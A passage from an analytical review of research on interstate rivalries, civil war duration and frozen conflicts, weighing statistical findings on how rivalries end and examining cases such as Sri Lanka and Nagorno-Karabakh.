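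The difference may come from whether researchers count wars or pairs of opposing states. Suppose five states fight five others, and three of the 25 opposing pairs are rivals. A researcher who counts wars will call this a war between rivals, while one who counts pairs will find that only 12 percent of them are rivals. World wars make the gap especially large, because they draw in many states that had no earlier quarrel with each other.

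*What is Strategic Rivalry?* (Echevarria 2026) makes a stronger claim, that interstate rivals have "caused" roughly 80 percent of history's wars, but the counts show only that rivals fought in them. Two states may become rivals because they contest a valuable province, and go to war over it too, in which case the rivalry itself may contribute little to the war. Although most wars involve rivals, more than half of the rivalries on Thompson's list never led to war.

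Klein and colleagues found that most wars within rivalries occur at or near the outset. India and Pakistan fit this pattern only in part, since only the first of their four wars came at the outset. The early cluster could mean that rivals learn to limit their hostility, or that a war often turns two states into rivals, so that the war and the rivalry have the same starting date.

### Whether rivalries harden or wear out

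Diehl and Goertz explain why rivalries persist with punctuated equilibrium, a theory from evolutionary biology in which species change little for long periods and then change quickly. They argue that rivals settle into a pattern of hostility early and keep to it until a political shock, such as a world war or a revolution, breaks it. The early wars fit this account because they suggest that the relationship takes shape near the start.

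Hensel, one of Diehl's doctoral students, disagreed. In *The evolution of interstate rivalry*, he argued that rivalry develops gradually and that scholars had missed this by studying only pairs they already knew to be long-term rivals. Using logistic regression and event history analysis, he found that as two adversaries' history of conflict grew longer, another conflict became more likely and their confrontations tended to escalate further. The outcome of the last dispute, the issue at stake, relative strength and whether the two states were democracies all affected the chance of another conflict, but became less likely to end the rivalry as it went on.

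Bennett (1998), in *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration*, seems to contradict both accounts. He studied 63 enduring rivalries and estimated their hazard rate, which here means the chance that a rivalry ends in a given year if it has not ended already. He used a Weibull model, in which the hazard rate at age *t* is

*h*(*t*) = λ*p**t*^(*p* − 1)

The constant λ sets the general level of the rate at which rivalries end, and *p* determines how that rate changes with age. If *p* is 1, a rivalry is as likely to end in its fortieth year as in its fifth. If *p* is 2, the chance doubles between the twentieth year and the fortieth. Bennett found that the chance of ending increased strongly with age. The model cannot represent a rivalry that becomes less likely to end for twenty years and then more likely, because the rate cannot change direction.

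Hensel and Bennett could both be right, because they measured different events. Disputes and endings can both become more common as rivalries age if quiet years become less common. For example, of 100 rivalries that are ten years old, perhaps 40 have a dispute in the next year, 2 end and 58 stay quiet. Of 100 that are forty years old, perhaps 50 have a dispute, 5 end and 45 stay quiet.

Selection could also produce Hensel's pattern even if no rivalry hardened. Imagine 1,000 pairs of states that have just had their first dispute. Half are quarrelsome and always have an 80 percent chance of another dispute, while the other half always have a 20 percent chance. The table follows the pairs that keep having disputes.

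| Disputes so far | Pairs remaining | Quarrelsome pairs among them | Share that go on to another dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 2 | 500 | 400 | 68% |
| 3 | 340 | 320 | 76% |
| 4 | 260 | 256 | 79% |

In the example, the chance of another dispute appears to rise with every dispute because the peaceful pairs drop out, even though no pair has changed. Hensel's analysis reduces this problem by considering several measurable differences between adversaries, but he could not measure everything that makes two governments likely to quarrel.

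The same kind of selection would produce the opposite of Bennett's finding that rivalries become more likely to end as they age. If some rivalries are easy to end and others hard, the easy ones tend to end first, and the average chance of ending among those that remain falls with age. For example, if half of all rivalries have a 10 percent chance of ending each year and the rest have a 1 percent chance, the average starts at 5.5 percent and falls toward 1 percent. Unmeasured differences of this kind therefore cannot explain the increase Bennett found.

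Bennett's result could have other causes. If a rivalry must include 25 years of disputes to count, and researchers measure its age from the first dispute, rivalries will appear to start ending only after 25 years. Bennett's later starting point removes most of this effect. The effect of dates is harder to remove, because many rivalries that began just after the Second World War would have been about 45 years old when the Cold War ended. If some of them ended because the Cold War did, a statistical model could mistake the effect of the date for an effect of age. Bennett also found that some causal relationships seem to differ before and after the Second World War.

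Still, a rising chance of ending is hard to reconcile with the idea that hostility simply becomes entrenched. It fits better with the idea that rivals learn about each other or tire, though neither explains why so many rivals took decades to do so.

### The length of the quiet between disputes

If rivalries hardened with each dispute, the quiet periods between disputes would get shorter. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues collected 2,369 such periods from Correlates of War data for 1816 to 2014 in *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023). Each period runs from the end of one war or lesser dispute to the start of the next between the same two states.

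They tested whether the length of one interval was correlated with the length of the next in seven pairs of states with at least 20 intervals each: China–Russia, China–United States, France–Germany, India–Pakistan, Iran–Iraq, Israel–Syria and Russia–United States. If a rivalry escalated steadily, its intervals would shorten over time, so neighboring intervals would be similar in length. None of the pairs showed a significant correlation.

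This counts against both steady hardening and a steady decline in hostility, at least for these pairs, but the test is fairly weak. With 20 to 39 intervals, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.2 to 0.3 to stand out from chance, and a slow trend among very uneven intervals could fall below that. The seven pairs are also among the most quarrelsome in the data, so if hardening happens during the first few disputes, they may have finished hardening long ago. Okamoto and colleagues looked only at timing, so disputes could have become more or less violent without affecting their results.

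They also found that the lengths of the intervals approximately follow a power law, meaning that intervals of length *x* occur with a frequency proportional to *x*^(−γ). This holds for intervals between about 250 days and 55 years, which make up about 80 percent of the total. For all pairs together, γ is about 1.3. Among the seven pairs it ranges from 0.96 for France and Germany to 2.17 for India and Pakistan.

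A value of 2, close to the estimate for Russia and the United States, means that a quiet period of any length has an even chance of lasting at least as long again, provided there is no upper limit on length. After one quiet year, there is a 50 percent chance of at least one more, and after ten quiet years, the same chance of at least ten more. If disputes instead arrived at a constant rate that gave each year an even chance of staying quiet, the chance of ten more quiet years after the first ten would be less than one in a thousand.

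A long period without conflict suggests that another is less likely to start soon, but long intervals that end in another conflict are much more common than they would be if conflicts started at a constant rate. The evidence that the intervals follow a power law is stronger for all pairs of states together than for each of the seven pairs separately. When Okamoto and colleagues fitted a constant rate over the range of intervals where it fit best, they could reject it for only three pairs, which did not include India and Pakistan.

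Okamoto and colleagues propose that states use force to communicate. A state that dislikes the current situation wants to act promptly, but it also responds seriously to its opponent's last move, and balancing the two produces the power law. The derivation assumes that what two governments communicate at the level of national strategy depends only on the timing of their conflicts, which the researchers leave for others to check. A less ambitious explanation is that most rivalries have heated years and calm years, each with its own rate of disputes. Mixing different rates can also produce many short intervals and a few very long ones, so the shape of the curve isn't enough to determine what the states were doing.

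### What comes before the end

Diehl and Goertz think that shocks break the pattern of a rivalry and so help end it, but shocks are so common that this is hard to test. Suppose that 80 percent of ongoing rivalries have had a shock within the past ten years. Finding that 85 percent of endings followed a shock within ten years would then be very weak evidence that shocks end rivalries. The result also depends on how much time the researcher allows between shock and ending. A researcher who allows ten years would link a shock in 1991 to an ending in 1999, but one who allows only five would not.

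Bennett tested shocks together with security concerns, democracy, regime change and the importance of the disputed issue as possible causes of the end of a rivalry. His results for shocks and security concerns depended on how he measured them. He found that domestic politics and the importance of the issue were the most likely causes. In other work that Cox reviews, Diehl and J. Michael Greig found that rivalries tended to de-escalate when at least one of the two states was becoming more democratic. Cox warns that many of these findings depend heavily on how the data are coded, and that changing the period studied can reverse a conclusion.

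Domestic politics may affect how long a rivalry lasts because a rivalry hurts some groups in a country and benefits others. Exporters may lose a market across the border while army officers gain a larger budget, and a leader who depends on the officers has less reason to make peace. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* (2018) tests this idea with data on whether each new leader relied on the same groups as the last one. When a new leader relied on different groups, the probability that a rivalry would end rose "dramatically," and regime change had a separate effect.

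The distinction improves on earlier work, which used regime change as a stand-in for a change in who rules. An election can move power from a party of landowners to a party of exporters without changing the regime, and a coup can abolish a constitution while the same families stay in charge.

Even a large proportional effect may not end many rivalries. If a rivalry has a 2 percent chance of ending in an ordinary year and a change of support doubles that chance for one year, the rivalry still has a 96 percent chance of surviving that year. If the higher chance lasts, half of such rivalries will end within about 17 years instead of 34. Voters may also tire of a rivalry and choose a new government to end it, in which case the change of support is part of how the rivalry ends, not an independent cause.

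A new leader can also make a rivalry worse by reviving the uncertainty about resolve that Atkinson and colleagues describe. The two findings are compatible if new leaders make rivalries less predictable, with more peace initiatives and more crises. However, leaders who fear losing office may have reasons to avoid conflict. Cox cites work by Giacomo Chiozza and H. E. Goemans, who found that such leaders were less likely to start wars than leaders who felt secure, in both democracies and autocracies.

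### Four rivalries compared

Cox argues that a rivalry can end only after at least one of the two states has failed badly both abroad and at home. Failure weakens the hawks in government, and a leader in domestic trouble wants to spend less on the rivalry. He tested this by comparing two rivalries that ended and two that didn't. Many case studies cover only successful peace processes, so they cannot show whether the same conditions existed where peace failed.

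Egypt lost a war to Israel in 1967 and had serious domestic problems. President Nasser used the crisis to remove hard-line opponents, and Egyptian policy softened. Israel did not respond until after the 1973 war. It won that war, but the Arab armies performed better than Israeli officials had expected. Years of economic trouble followed. Israel and Egypt signed two agreements to separate their forces and, in 1979, a peace treaty.

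Syria also lost the 1967 war, and the more moderate Hafiz al-Asad defeated the radical Salah Jadid in a struggle over foreign and domestic policy. Syria and Israel agreed to separate their forces but did not agree on terms for a peace treaty.

The South American cases differ in a similar way. Peru's president, Augusto Leguía, took a dispute with Chile to arbitration and lost. He had already driven opponents of peace out of his government, so he was free to negotiate. Chile was diplomatically isolated after staying out of the First World War, and its poorer classes were demanding a share of power. Its new ruler, Carlos Ibáñez, signed an agreement with Peru.

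Ecuador suffered a diplomatic setback and a revolution in 1925 and began to reconsider its position toward Peru. But Peru had little interest in talking. It had obtained much of the land it wanted through a separate agreement with Colombia, to which Ecuador had ceded territory that Peru claimed. Peru and Ecuador remained rivals into the 1990s.

Cox concludes that failure both at home and abroad may be necessary to end a rivalry but is not enough. The claim that it is necessary is tentative, because there are only four cases and almost any state has some failure of both kinds over a decade. The comparison is more useful for showing why a change in one country may accomplish nothing. Ecuador became more willing to settle just as Peru lost its reason to. If both governments must be willing at the same time, and each is willing only occasionally, a rivalry can outlast many sincere attempts to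 end it.

The Peruvian cases also suggest that a border settlement may calm a rivalry by removing the issue that connected one dispute to the next. This is consistent with Bennett's finding that the importance of the issue affects when rivalries end. But governments usually sign such agreements after deciding to stop competing, so the treaty may record a change of policy that would have calmed the rivalry anyway.

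### Allies and enemies of both sides

Colombia's role in the dispute between Peru and Ecuador illustrates a weakness of studying rivals two at a time. *Triangles, Major Powers, and Rivalry Duration* (2023) looks at the other states to which each rival has ties, and distinguishes three situations:

- Both rivals have the same ally. It can pass information between them, and a rivalry is more likely to end.
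- Both rivals have the same enemy. Each has a reason to save its strength for that enemy, which also makes an ending more likely.
- A third state is one rival's ally and the other's enemy. This ties the rivalry into opposing blocs and helps it last.

Common allies and divided third parties are more likely to influence rivalries between two minor powers, while common enemies are more likely to influence rivalries between a major power and a minor one.

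China is an ally of Pakistan and a rival of India, so it belongs to the third situation. India has to plan for both neighbors at once, and a concession to Pakistan may look like a concession to China. Patrons therefore connect one conflict to another, in addition to supplying money and weapons. The pattern could also have a simpler cause, because states choose their allies, and two governments that expect a long rivalry have good reason to look for allies among each other's enemies.

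### How often rivalries end peacefully

Echevarria, who teaches strategy at the U.S. Army War College, uses figures from a 2013 book by Karen Rasler and colleagues, *How Rivalries End*, to examine how states win rivalries. The figures cover 139 rivalries since 1815. He writes that 76 (55 percent) ended peacefully as the competition de-escalated, and that in another 62 (45 percent) one side lost its capacity to compete.

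These numbers add up to 138. He divides the second group into 48 rivalries that ended in a decisive military defeat or a collapse under the strain of a long conflict, and 15 in which one side acknowledged the other's superiority and gave up to avoid war. These add up to 63, which with the other 76 makes 139, so the figure of 62 is probably a slip. The percentages are the same either way.

Echevarria writes that the odds of a peaceful ending are "little better than a coin toss," but this depends on how endings are classified. The 15 states that gave up did so without a war, and if they count as peaceful endings, the total is 91 of 139, or 65 percent. A rivalry that ended peacefully may still have included wars. Egypt and Israel, for example, fought several before they signed a treaty.

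These figures also don't give the odds for any particular rivalry today, although the comparison with a coin toss implies that they do. All 139 rivalries in the count had ended. Rivalries that still exist may continue for decades, and they could differ from those that have ended.

When rivals cannot eliminate each other, a smaller share of their rivalries should end in decisive defeat. How much smaller is unknown, because the 48 cases combine military defeat with collapse. A state that cannot destroy its opponent may still outlast it if the strain of competing makes the opponent collapse. Echevarria recommends that the United States try something similar by closing off a rival's options, for example in technology, before the rival can use them. He accepts that a rival might go to war if it loses too much of its capacity too quickly, which is the danger in Powell's model of a declining state.

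### Silence, survival and strength

In most lists, a rivalry ends when enough years have passed without a militarized dispute. But two states can stop threatening each other while still claiming the same territory. Bennett (1997), in *Measuring Rivalry Termination, 1816-1992*, proposed a stricter rule that also requires public documents or statements showing that the two sides have settled the issue. When he applied it to an existing list of rivalries, many end dates changed significantly, and a model of rivalry termination gave different results when tested with the new dates.

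The date chosen for the end of a rivalry can affect what appears to have caused it to end. Suppose two states have their last dispute in 1950, one of them elects a new government in 1974, and they sign a border treaty in 1975. The election looks like an important cause if the rivalry ended with the treaty, but it can't have been a cause if the rivalry ended with the last dispute, 24 years before the election.

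Okamoto and colleagues' fitted curve implies that, within the range where the power law holds, roughly a quarter of the intervals between conflicts last more than ten years. A rule that declared a rivalry over after ten quiet years would have been wrong in all of those cases. But their data include only quiet periods that ended in another conflict, so they cannot show what share of ten-year silences are permanent.

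Missing disputes also make the intervals between conflicts look longer than they were, especially in the nineteenth century, for which records are poorer. Okamoto and colleagues simulated this by randomly deleting conflicts from an artificial series. The remaining intervals still followed a power law, but with a lower γ, as if conflict had been less frequent. In the real data, γ rises from 1.18 in the early nineteenth century to 1.71 after the Cold War. That could mean states clash more often now, or that historians have overlooked more of the early clashes. *Closing the Gap Between Threat and Rival* (Echevarria 2026) lists trusting the data among the risks of basing military plans on rivalry research.

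These lists include only pairs of states whose disputes continued long enough to count as enduring rivalries. They leave out pairs that settled after three disputes, for example, and pairs in which one state conquered the other after two. Someone who studies only enduring rivalries can find out why some lasted forty years and others seventy, but not why most quarrels between states ended sooner. To answer that, researchers have to start from the first dispute, as Hensel recommended, and include the pairs that never became rivals.

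For studying rivals that cannot eliminate each other, the largest gap in these datasets is that they do not record whether either side could have done so. Klein and colleagues compare the rivals' power, and Thompson requires them to be in the same competitive league, but relative power alone does not determine whether one state can eliminate another. Two equally strong states might each be able to destroy the other with a surprise attack, and a much weaker state might be safe because it has nuclear weapons, mountains or a powerful ally. Thompson and Dreyer list Bolivia and Chile as rivals since 1836, but the entry does not show whether Chile was unable to eliminate Bolivia or never had a reason to try.

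## Data on long civil wars and frozen conflicts

Most of the world's armed conflicts are between a government and rebels, so lists of rival states leave them out. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Only eight were between states, though that was also a record. Organized violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people that year. Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026) gives a total of more than 255,000, although it also uses UCDP data.

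The Uppsala program includes a conflict in a given year if fighting between a government and another organized party kills at least 25 people, and calls it a war if the fighting kills at least 1,000. Only 13 of the 65 conflicts were wars. Smaller conflicts can drop out of the data without anybody making peace, because the program counts deaths by calendar year. Pettersson (2026), in *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook*, explains that 30 deaths between June and September make a year of conflict, while the same 30 deaths between November and February may leave both years below the threshold.

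### How long civil wars last

Fearon used a higher threshold in his 2004 study, counting only civil wars that killed at least 1,000 people in total and 100 a year on average, with at least 100 deaths on each side. The last condition excludes massacres of people who could not fight back. Between 1945 and 1999, 128 wars qualified.

He dated the start of each war to the first year in which 100 people died, or to a violent event that led to sustained fighting. A war ended with a military victory, a general demobilization, or a truce or peace agreement followed by two years of peace. If one of the main parties lost and the winners then fought each other, he counted a new war. He therefore listed Afghanistan's war against its Soviet-backed government separately from the later war among the victors, although residents of Kabul might have experienced them as one war.

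A quarter of the wars lasted two years or less, and another quarter lasted at least 12 years. When the data end, 25 wars were still in progress, including the six longest, so leaving them out would make civil wars look much shorter than they are. Fearon included them by fitting a Weibull model, the kind Bennett used for rivalries, which treats an unfinished war as lasting at least as long as it already has. The model gives an estimated median of 7.1 years and a mean of 11.1.

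Civil wars broke out at a rate of about 2.3 a year and ended at about 1.85 a year, so the number of ongoing wars grew by nearly one every two years. By 1999, the average war in progress had already lasted almost 16 years. That is longer than the average for all wars because short wars are less likely to be in progress at any given time. If one 1-year war and one 20-year war started every year, there would eventually be twenty long wars in progress for every short one.

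Fearon then compared different kinds of civil war:

| Kind of war | Number | Median length (years) | Mean length (years) | Median for all other wars (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coups and popular revolutions | 22 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Wars against colonial empires | 13 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| Peripheral minority against state-backed settlers | 21 | 23.2 | 33.7 | 5.8 |
| Rebels funded by contraband | 17 | 28.1 | 48.2 | 6.0 |

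Coups and revolutions usually end quickly because they rely on soldiers and officials changing sides. The government falls if enough of them do, and otherwise it crushes the plotters. Guerrillas in a border region seldom expect the government to collapse. They hope to win militarily or to inflict enough losses to get a better deal, and both take time.

The wars between minorities and settlers, which Fearon calls "sons of the soil" wars, typically begin when a government helps farmers from the majority group move into a minority's home region. He also included wars over oil or minerals in such regions. For example, the rebellion in Bangladesh's Chittagong Hills lasted 22 years, and the one in the southern Philippines had lasted 33 years by 2000. But the Abkhaz war in Georgia, which he also put in this group, lasted only three years.

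The figures for contraband are uncertain because 10 of the 17 wars were still in progress, and the estimates depend on extending a curve beyond the data. A mean of 48 years is hard to verify with records that cover only 55. Causation may also be reversed, since Fearon suspects that any rebel group that survives long enough will eventually move into drug trafficking.

When he considered the categories together, he found that a conflict over land roughly tripled a war's expected length and contraband funding multiplied it by about 2.6. Ethnic diversity, income, population and democracy had little independent effect. Poor countries had longer wars, but mainly because the short wars in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took place in relatively rich countries, and partly because wars over land or funded by contraband were more common in poor countries.

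Across all 128 civil wars Fearon studied, the chance of a war ending fell slightly with each year. Once he accounted for the different kinds of war, that chance rose by about a third between the fifth year and the twentieth, so civil wars of a given kind do not seem to become harder to end as they age. The overall decline appeared because the shorter kinds of war tended to end first, leaving mostly the longer kinds. The same selection effect complicates research on rivalries.

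### Why small wars last

Fearon's data show little sign that more deaths make a civil war end sooner, though they might be expected to, because both sides have more reason to stop. The expected length of a war falls from 15.1 years when about 500 people die each year to 8.2 years when 39,000 do, but this relationship disappears once he accounts for the kinds of war. That is almost entirely because wars between minorities and settlers last long and kill relatively few people each year.

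As Fearon suggests, a small band in remote hills is hard to eliminate and may not be worth the effort. It is also too weak to force concessions from the government. *It Takes Two* (Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan 2009) argues that strong rebels tend to fight short wars and win concessions, while weak ones can fight for a long time if they operate far enough from the center. Data on individual rebel groups supported many of the paper's predictions.

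A border can protect rebels just as remote hills can. After 2001 the Taliban regrouped partly in Pakistan, where American ground forces seldom followed them.

### Retests with data on rebel groups

Fearon used the same wars to form his categories and to measure their effects, so ordinary significance tests make the categories look more reliable than they are. Testing them on other data would be fairer.

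*Ethnicity, the State, and the Duration of Civil War* (Wucherpfennig, Metternich and colleagues, 2012) examined 290 rebel groups in 198 conflicts between 1946 and 2005. It counted a rebel group as ethnic if it recruited from an ethnic group and publicly claimed to fight for it, and recorded whether the government excluded that ethnic group from national power. The Kurdistan Workers' Party in Turkey, for instance, fought for an excluded group, while some Hutu rebels in Burundi in the early 1990s fought for a group that had a share of power.

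An estimated half of the rebel groups linked to ethnic groups excluded by the state stop fighting within 4.5 years, compared with 1.5 years for those linked to included groups and 2.6 years for those with no ethnic link. Ethnicity alone had only a weak effect, so rebels who share a language or ancestry do not seem to fight longer unless the state has excluded their people.

Wucherpfennig and colleagues argue that exclusion prolongs fighting because people who have suffered discrimination are more willing to accept the hardship and danger of a rebellion, and a government that has excluded them has more to fear from losing power to them. Their data show that exclusion and long fighting go together, but they don't show how individual fighters or ministers reasoned. Governments may also exclude the groups from which they already expect the most determined resistance.

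Conflicts over land and settlers had no significant effect when the researchers added them to their analysis. This does not fully refute Fearon, because 28 of the 30 pairs of governments and rebel groups in this category also involved an excluded ethnic group, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. But the combined effect was smaller than the one Fearon found. A rebel group with both features was about 40 percent less likely to stop fighting in any given period than one with no ethnic link. Fearon's estimates imply that a war over land was about three-quarters less likely to end than a war with none of the features he identified.

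Part of this gap may come from counting groups instead of wars, since a war can continue after one of its rebel groups makes peace. In the southern Philippines, the Moro National Liberation Front signed a peace agreement in 1996, while the rival Moro Islamic Liberation Front kept fighting.

Several of these wars have also ended in settlements, including those in the Chittagong Hills in 1997 and in Aceh, Indonesia, in 2005, so governments and rebels can sometimes overcome the commitment problem in Fearon's game. Monitors from the European Union and Southeast Asian states oversaw the Aceh agreement, and Fearon recommended this type of monitoring.

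His finding about contraband held up better. Rebel groups were about 30 percent less likely to stop fighting where the conflict zone contained gems, oil or drugs. Gems and oil, at least, were in the ground before the war, so the war cannot have created them. However, their presence doesn't prove that the rebels were selling them.

Fearon found no relationship between democracy and the length of civil wars, but Wucherpfennig and colleagues found that rebels fighting democracies lasted much longer. They suggest that voters may keep a democratic government from fighting as ruthlessly as a dictatorship would. They also found that no single country, such as India or Israel, was responsible for the result.

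### War as a business

If resources prolong wars, rebels may be fighting for what they earn during the war rather than what they would gain by winning. *On the Duration of Civil War* (Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom, 2004) compared three views of rebellion using data on large civil conflicts from 1960 to 2000. In the first, rebels treat war as an investment that pays off after victory. In the second, they treat it as a business that is profitable while it lasts. In the third, war is a mistake, because military optimism keeps the two sides from recognizing a deal that would benefit both.

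They found the evidence incompatible with the investment view but consistent with the other two. Wars tended to end sooner when the prices of a country's export commodities fell, as one would expect if rebels live off those exports. But the government also loses revenue when prices fall, so either side's loss of income could explain the result. In Fearon's game, a fall in either side's wartime income makes peace easier to reach.

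Fearon doubts that optimism can survive many years of fighting, which seems to conflict with the view that war is a mistake. Both could be right if mistakes explain why wars start and income explains why some continue. Collier and colleagues' general picture of civil war averages over short and long conflicts, which may have different causes.

They also found that low income, high inequality and moderate ethnic division prolonged wars. Fearon's results suggest that low income may prolong wars partly by making a country more prone to rebellions fought over land or funded by contraband.

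### When more parties must agree

Many civil wars have more than the two sides that formal models usually include. For *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, Cunningham (2006) collected monthly data on all the parties to each civil war that began after the Second World War. He counted the parties whose approval a settlement would need, which he calls veto players, and found a strong correlation between their number and the length of the war.

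His reasons are that with more parties, fewer settlements satisfy everyone and each party has to judge the strength of more opponents. Alliances also shift, and a party may hold out in the hope of getting better terms by signing last.

A war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last 13 years as a war with two, according to *The effects of veto players on conflict severity, genocide, and the duration* (Cunningham 2011). The need for all parties to be willing to settle at the same time can produce a difference this large. If each party is willing in one year out of three, randomly and independently, two parties will both be willing in one year out of nine, but four will all be willing in only one out of 81. The chance that 13 years pass without such a year is 22 percent with two parties and 85 percent with four.

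Rwanda's civil war, for example, had two combatants, who began to negotiate early and signed an agreement that could have ended it. Burundi's war went on for years before negotiations began, and it took another decade for all the significant rebel groups to leave the conflict. But Rwanda's agreement, signed in August 1993, did not last, and the genocide began the following April.

Cunningham's book, *Barriers to Peace in Civil War*, also reports some evidence that wars last longer when veto players are stronger or have more extreme aims. In Wucherpfennig and colleagues' data, each additional rebel group at the start of a conflict made the others about 17 percent less likely to stop fighting, but the result was only weakly significant. They counted every active group, whether or not it could have blocked a settlement, so the result is a rough test of Cunningham's argument.

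A foreign government can be a veto player too. *Blocking Resolution* (Cunningham 2010) distinguished states that joined a civil war to help one side or promote negotiations from states that had their own agenda. Wars lasted substantially longer when an outside state had its own agenda, and this effect was much larger than that of intervention in general. Such a state suffers less from the fighting than the people who live there and expects to gain less from a negotiated peace.

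Collier and colleagues found that military intervention on the rebels' side shortened wars. Fearon cites work by Dylan Balch-Lindsay and Andrew Enterline in which wars with outside intervention on both sides lasted longer. Both results could hold if help for one side can produce a victory while help for both produces a stalemate. But states may join some wars because they already expect them to be long or nearly won.

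### Wars that end without a settlement

The wars that followed the collapse of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia were among the shortest in Fearon's data. The 13 wars in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union had a median duration of 2.3 years. He thinks most were short because the rebels, backed by a strong power, faced a weak new state and could win early. But winning a war did not settle the conflict. Fearon counts the Abkhaz war as three years long, although Georgia and Abkhazia were still in dispute nearly two decades later.

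In *Frozen conflicts in world politics*, Klosek, Bahenský and colleagues (2021) collected frozen conflicts from around the world. They included a conflict only if it lacked a settlement and a stable peace, carried a continuing threat of renewed violence, and remained prominent in domestic politics. They started from existing lists of wars and, according to the Peace Research Center Prague, dropped any with fewer than 500 battle deaths. Two people then independently judged what the unresolved issue was in each conflict and how the conflict had ended, if it had.

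They found 42 frozen conflicts between 1946 and 2011. In 25 of them both parties were states, and in 17 one was a de facto state, which governs itself without general international recognition. The entries in Klosek, Bahenský and colleagues' *The Frozen Conflict Dataset* give these outcomes:

| Outcome by 2011 | Between two states | Involving a de facto state |
|---|---|---|
| Still unresolved | 12 | 11 |
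| Ended through negotiation | 9 | 2 |
| Ended by force | 2 | 2 |
| Faded as the issue lost importance | 2 | 2 |

More than half of the conflicts were unresolved when the data ended. The 11 that ended through negotiation had lasted a median of 24 years. Only two of those, in East Timor and South Sudan, involved a de facto state, and both territories became independent countries.

Some of the 42 entries are not independent of each other. Six come from the Korean War, because the dataset lists each pair of opponents separately. Four of the nine negotiated endings between states are China's reconciliations with the United States, Britain, Thailand and South Korea, none of which required dividing land that both countries claimed. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 accounts for another five endings, including those of Iraq's conflicts with Kuwait and with its own Kurdish region.

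Some of the labels are also debatable. The dataset lists Aceh as a conflict that faded, even though Indonesia and the rebels signed a peace agreement. It dates the frozen conflict between Sudan and its south from 1972 to 2011, a period that includes more than twenty years of full-scale civil war.

### What changes while a conflict is frozen

Smetana and Ludvík argue in *Between war and peace* (2018) that long quiet periods and sudden violence are part of the same process. Most thaws do not resolve the conflict, which then freezes again in a somewhat different form. The dataset does not show these cycles. For example, it has a single entry for the conflict between India and Pakistan, listed as beginning in 1949 and still unresolved in 2011.

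A frozen conflict can also lose importance without a thaw, as a by-product of other changes. Smetana and Ludvík call this withering. A resource may lose its value, people may move away, or the parties may develop other interests. In Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova, local leaders came to rely on trade with the European Union while still depending on Russia for support.

Patrons often determine how far a frozen conflict thaws. According to research cited by Smetana and Ludvík, Russia kept both negotiation and war from resolving the conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region that broke away from Azerbaijan as the Soviet Union collapsed. In Georgia, Russia went from supporting the breakaway regions to fighting for them. People inside a frozen conflict can also have reasons to preserve it, such as income from smuggling or the votes politicians gain from having a national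 enemy.

The idea of a cycle is useful as a description but hard to disprove. Talks count as one kind of thaw, fighting as the other, and anything quieter as a freeze, so almost any history fits. Smetana and Ludvík don't explain what starts a thaw or why most thaws fail to end the conflict. Their account still gives a reason not to treat a long quiet period as evidence of stability, because the balance of forces or a patron's interests may be changing during it.

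### Sri Lanka

In Sri Lanka, the Tamil Tigers fought from 1983 for a separate state in the north and east. Fearon described the war as a stalemate in 2004, but the government won it in 2009.

In 2004 the Tamil Tigers' eastern commander, Colonel Karuna, broke away with several thousand fighters. He later sided with the Sri Lankan government, which had retaken the east by mid-2007. The navy sank ships carrying weapons to the Tigers, and in 2006 the European Union and Canada banned the organization, which made it harder to raise money among Tamils abroad. The Tigers were losing the ability to replace their losses, which was how they had survived earlier defeats.

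The government also changed when Mahinda Rajapaksa became president in 2005, after the Tigers forced many Tamils to boycott the election. His government greatly expanded the army and was willing to continue the offensive despite enormous harm to civilians. A panel of experts appointed by the UN secretary-general later found credible allegations that as many as 40,000 civilians may have died in the final months of the war.

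The Tigers were strong enough to hold territory, with front lines and a capital, but this made them easier to destroy in one respect, because the army could surround them in a way it could not have surrounded scattered guerrillas. Wucherpfennig and colleagues found that rebels who control territory usually fight longer, but the territory protects them only while they can hold it.

Sri Lanka partly fits Acemoglu and colleagues' model of governments that fear a victorious army. Sarath Fonseka, who had commanded the army during its victory, ran against Rajapaksa for president in January 2010 and lost. The authorities arrested him two weeks later. But there was no coup, and the government had expanded the army despite that risk.

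### Nagorno-Karabakh

Armenian forces won the first war over Nagorno-Karabakh. When it ended with a ceasefire in 1994, they held most of the region and large areas of Azerbaijan around it. Negotiations over the next 26 years produced no settlement. Klein and colleagues include Armenia and Azerbaijan in their list of interstate rivalries but leave out the war that created the rivalry, because they classify it as a civil war.

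During those years Azerbaijan used its oil income to buy modern weapons, including Israeli and Turkish drones. In September 2020 it attacked with strong Turkish support, and in 44 days it recovered most of the surrounding land and part of Nagorno-Karabakh. Russia then brokered a ceasefire and sent about 2,000 peacekeepers to protect the part of Nagorno-Karabakh that Armenians still held.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it had less attention and force to spare for the Caucasus. That December, Azerbaijan began to block the only road from Armenia to Nagorno-Karabakh, and Russian peacekeepers did not reopen it. In September 2023 Azerbaijan attacked again, and the region's authorities surrendered within about a day. More than 100,000 Armenians, nearly the entire population, fled to Armenia.

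Azerbaijan's military advantage had grown gradually over many years, and in Powell's model such a slow shift should have allowed the two sides to adjust peacefully. Armenia could have returned some of the surrounding districts as its position weakened. But Smetana and Ludvík had noted in 2018 that diplomatic concessions lacked domestic support, and leaders who cannot offer small concessions may face a large loss later. Armenia's leaders may also have learned only from the fighting how far the balance had shifted.

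Georgia tried to retake its breakaway region of South Ossetia by force in August 2008, and Russia defeated it in five days. Russia was also the main outside power in the conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh, but it did not fight for that region. Comparing Georgia's army with South Ossetia's, or Azerbaijan's with Armenia's, would not have shown this difference.

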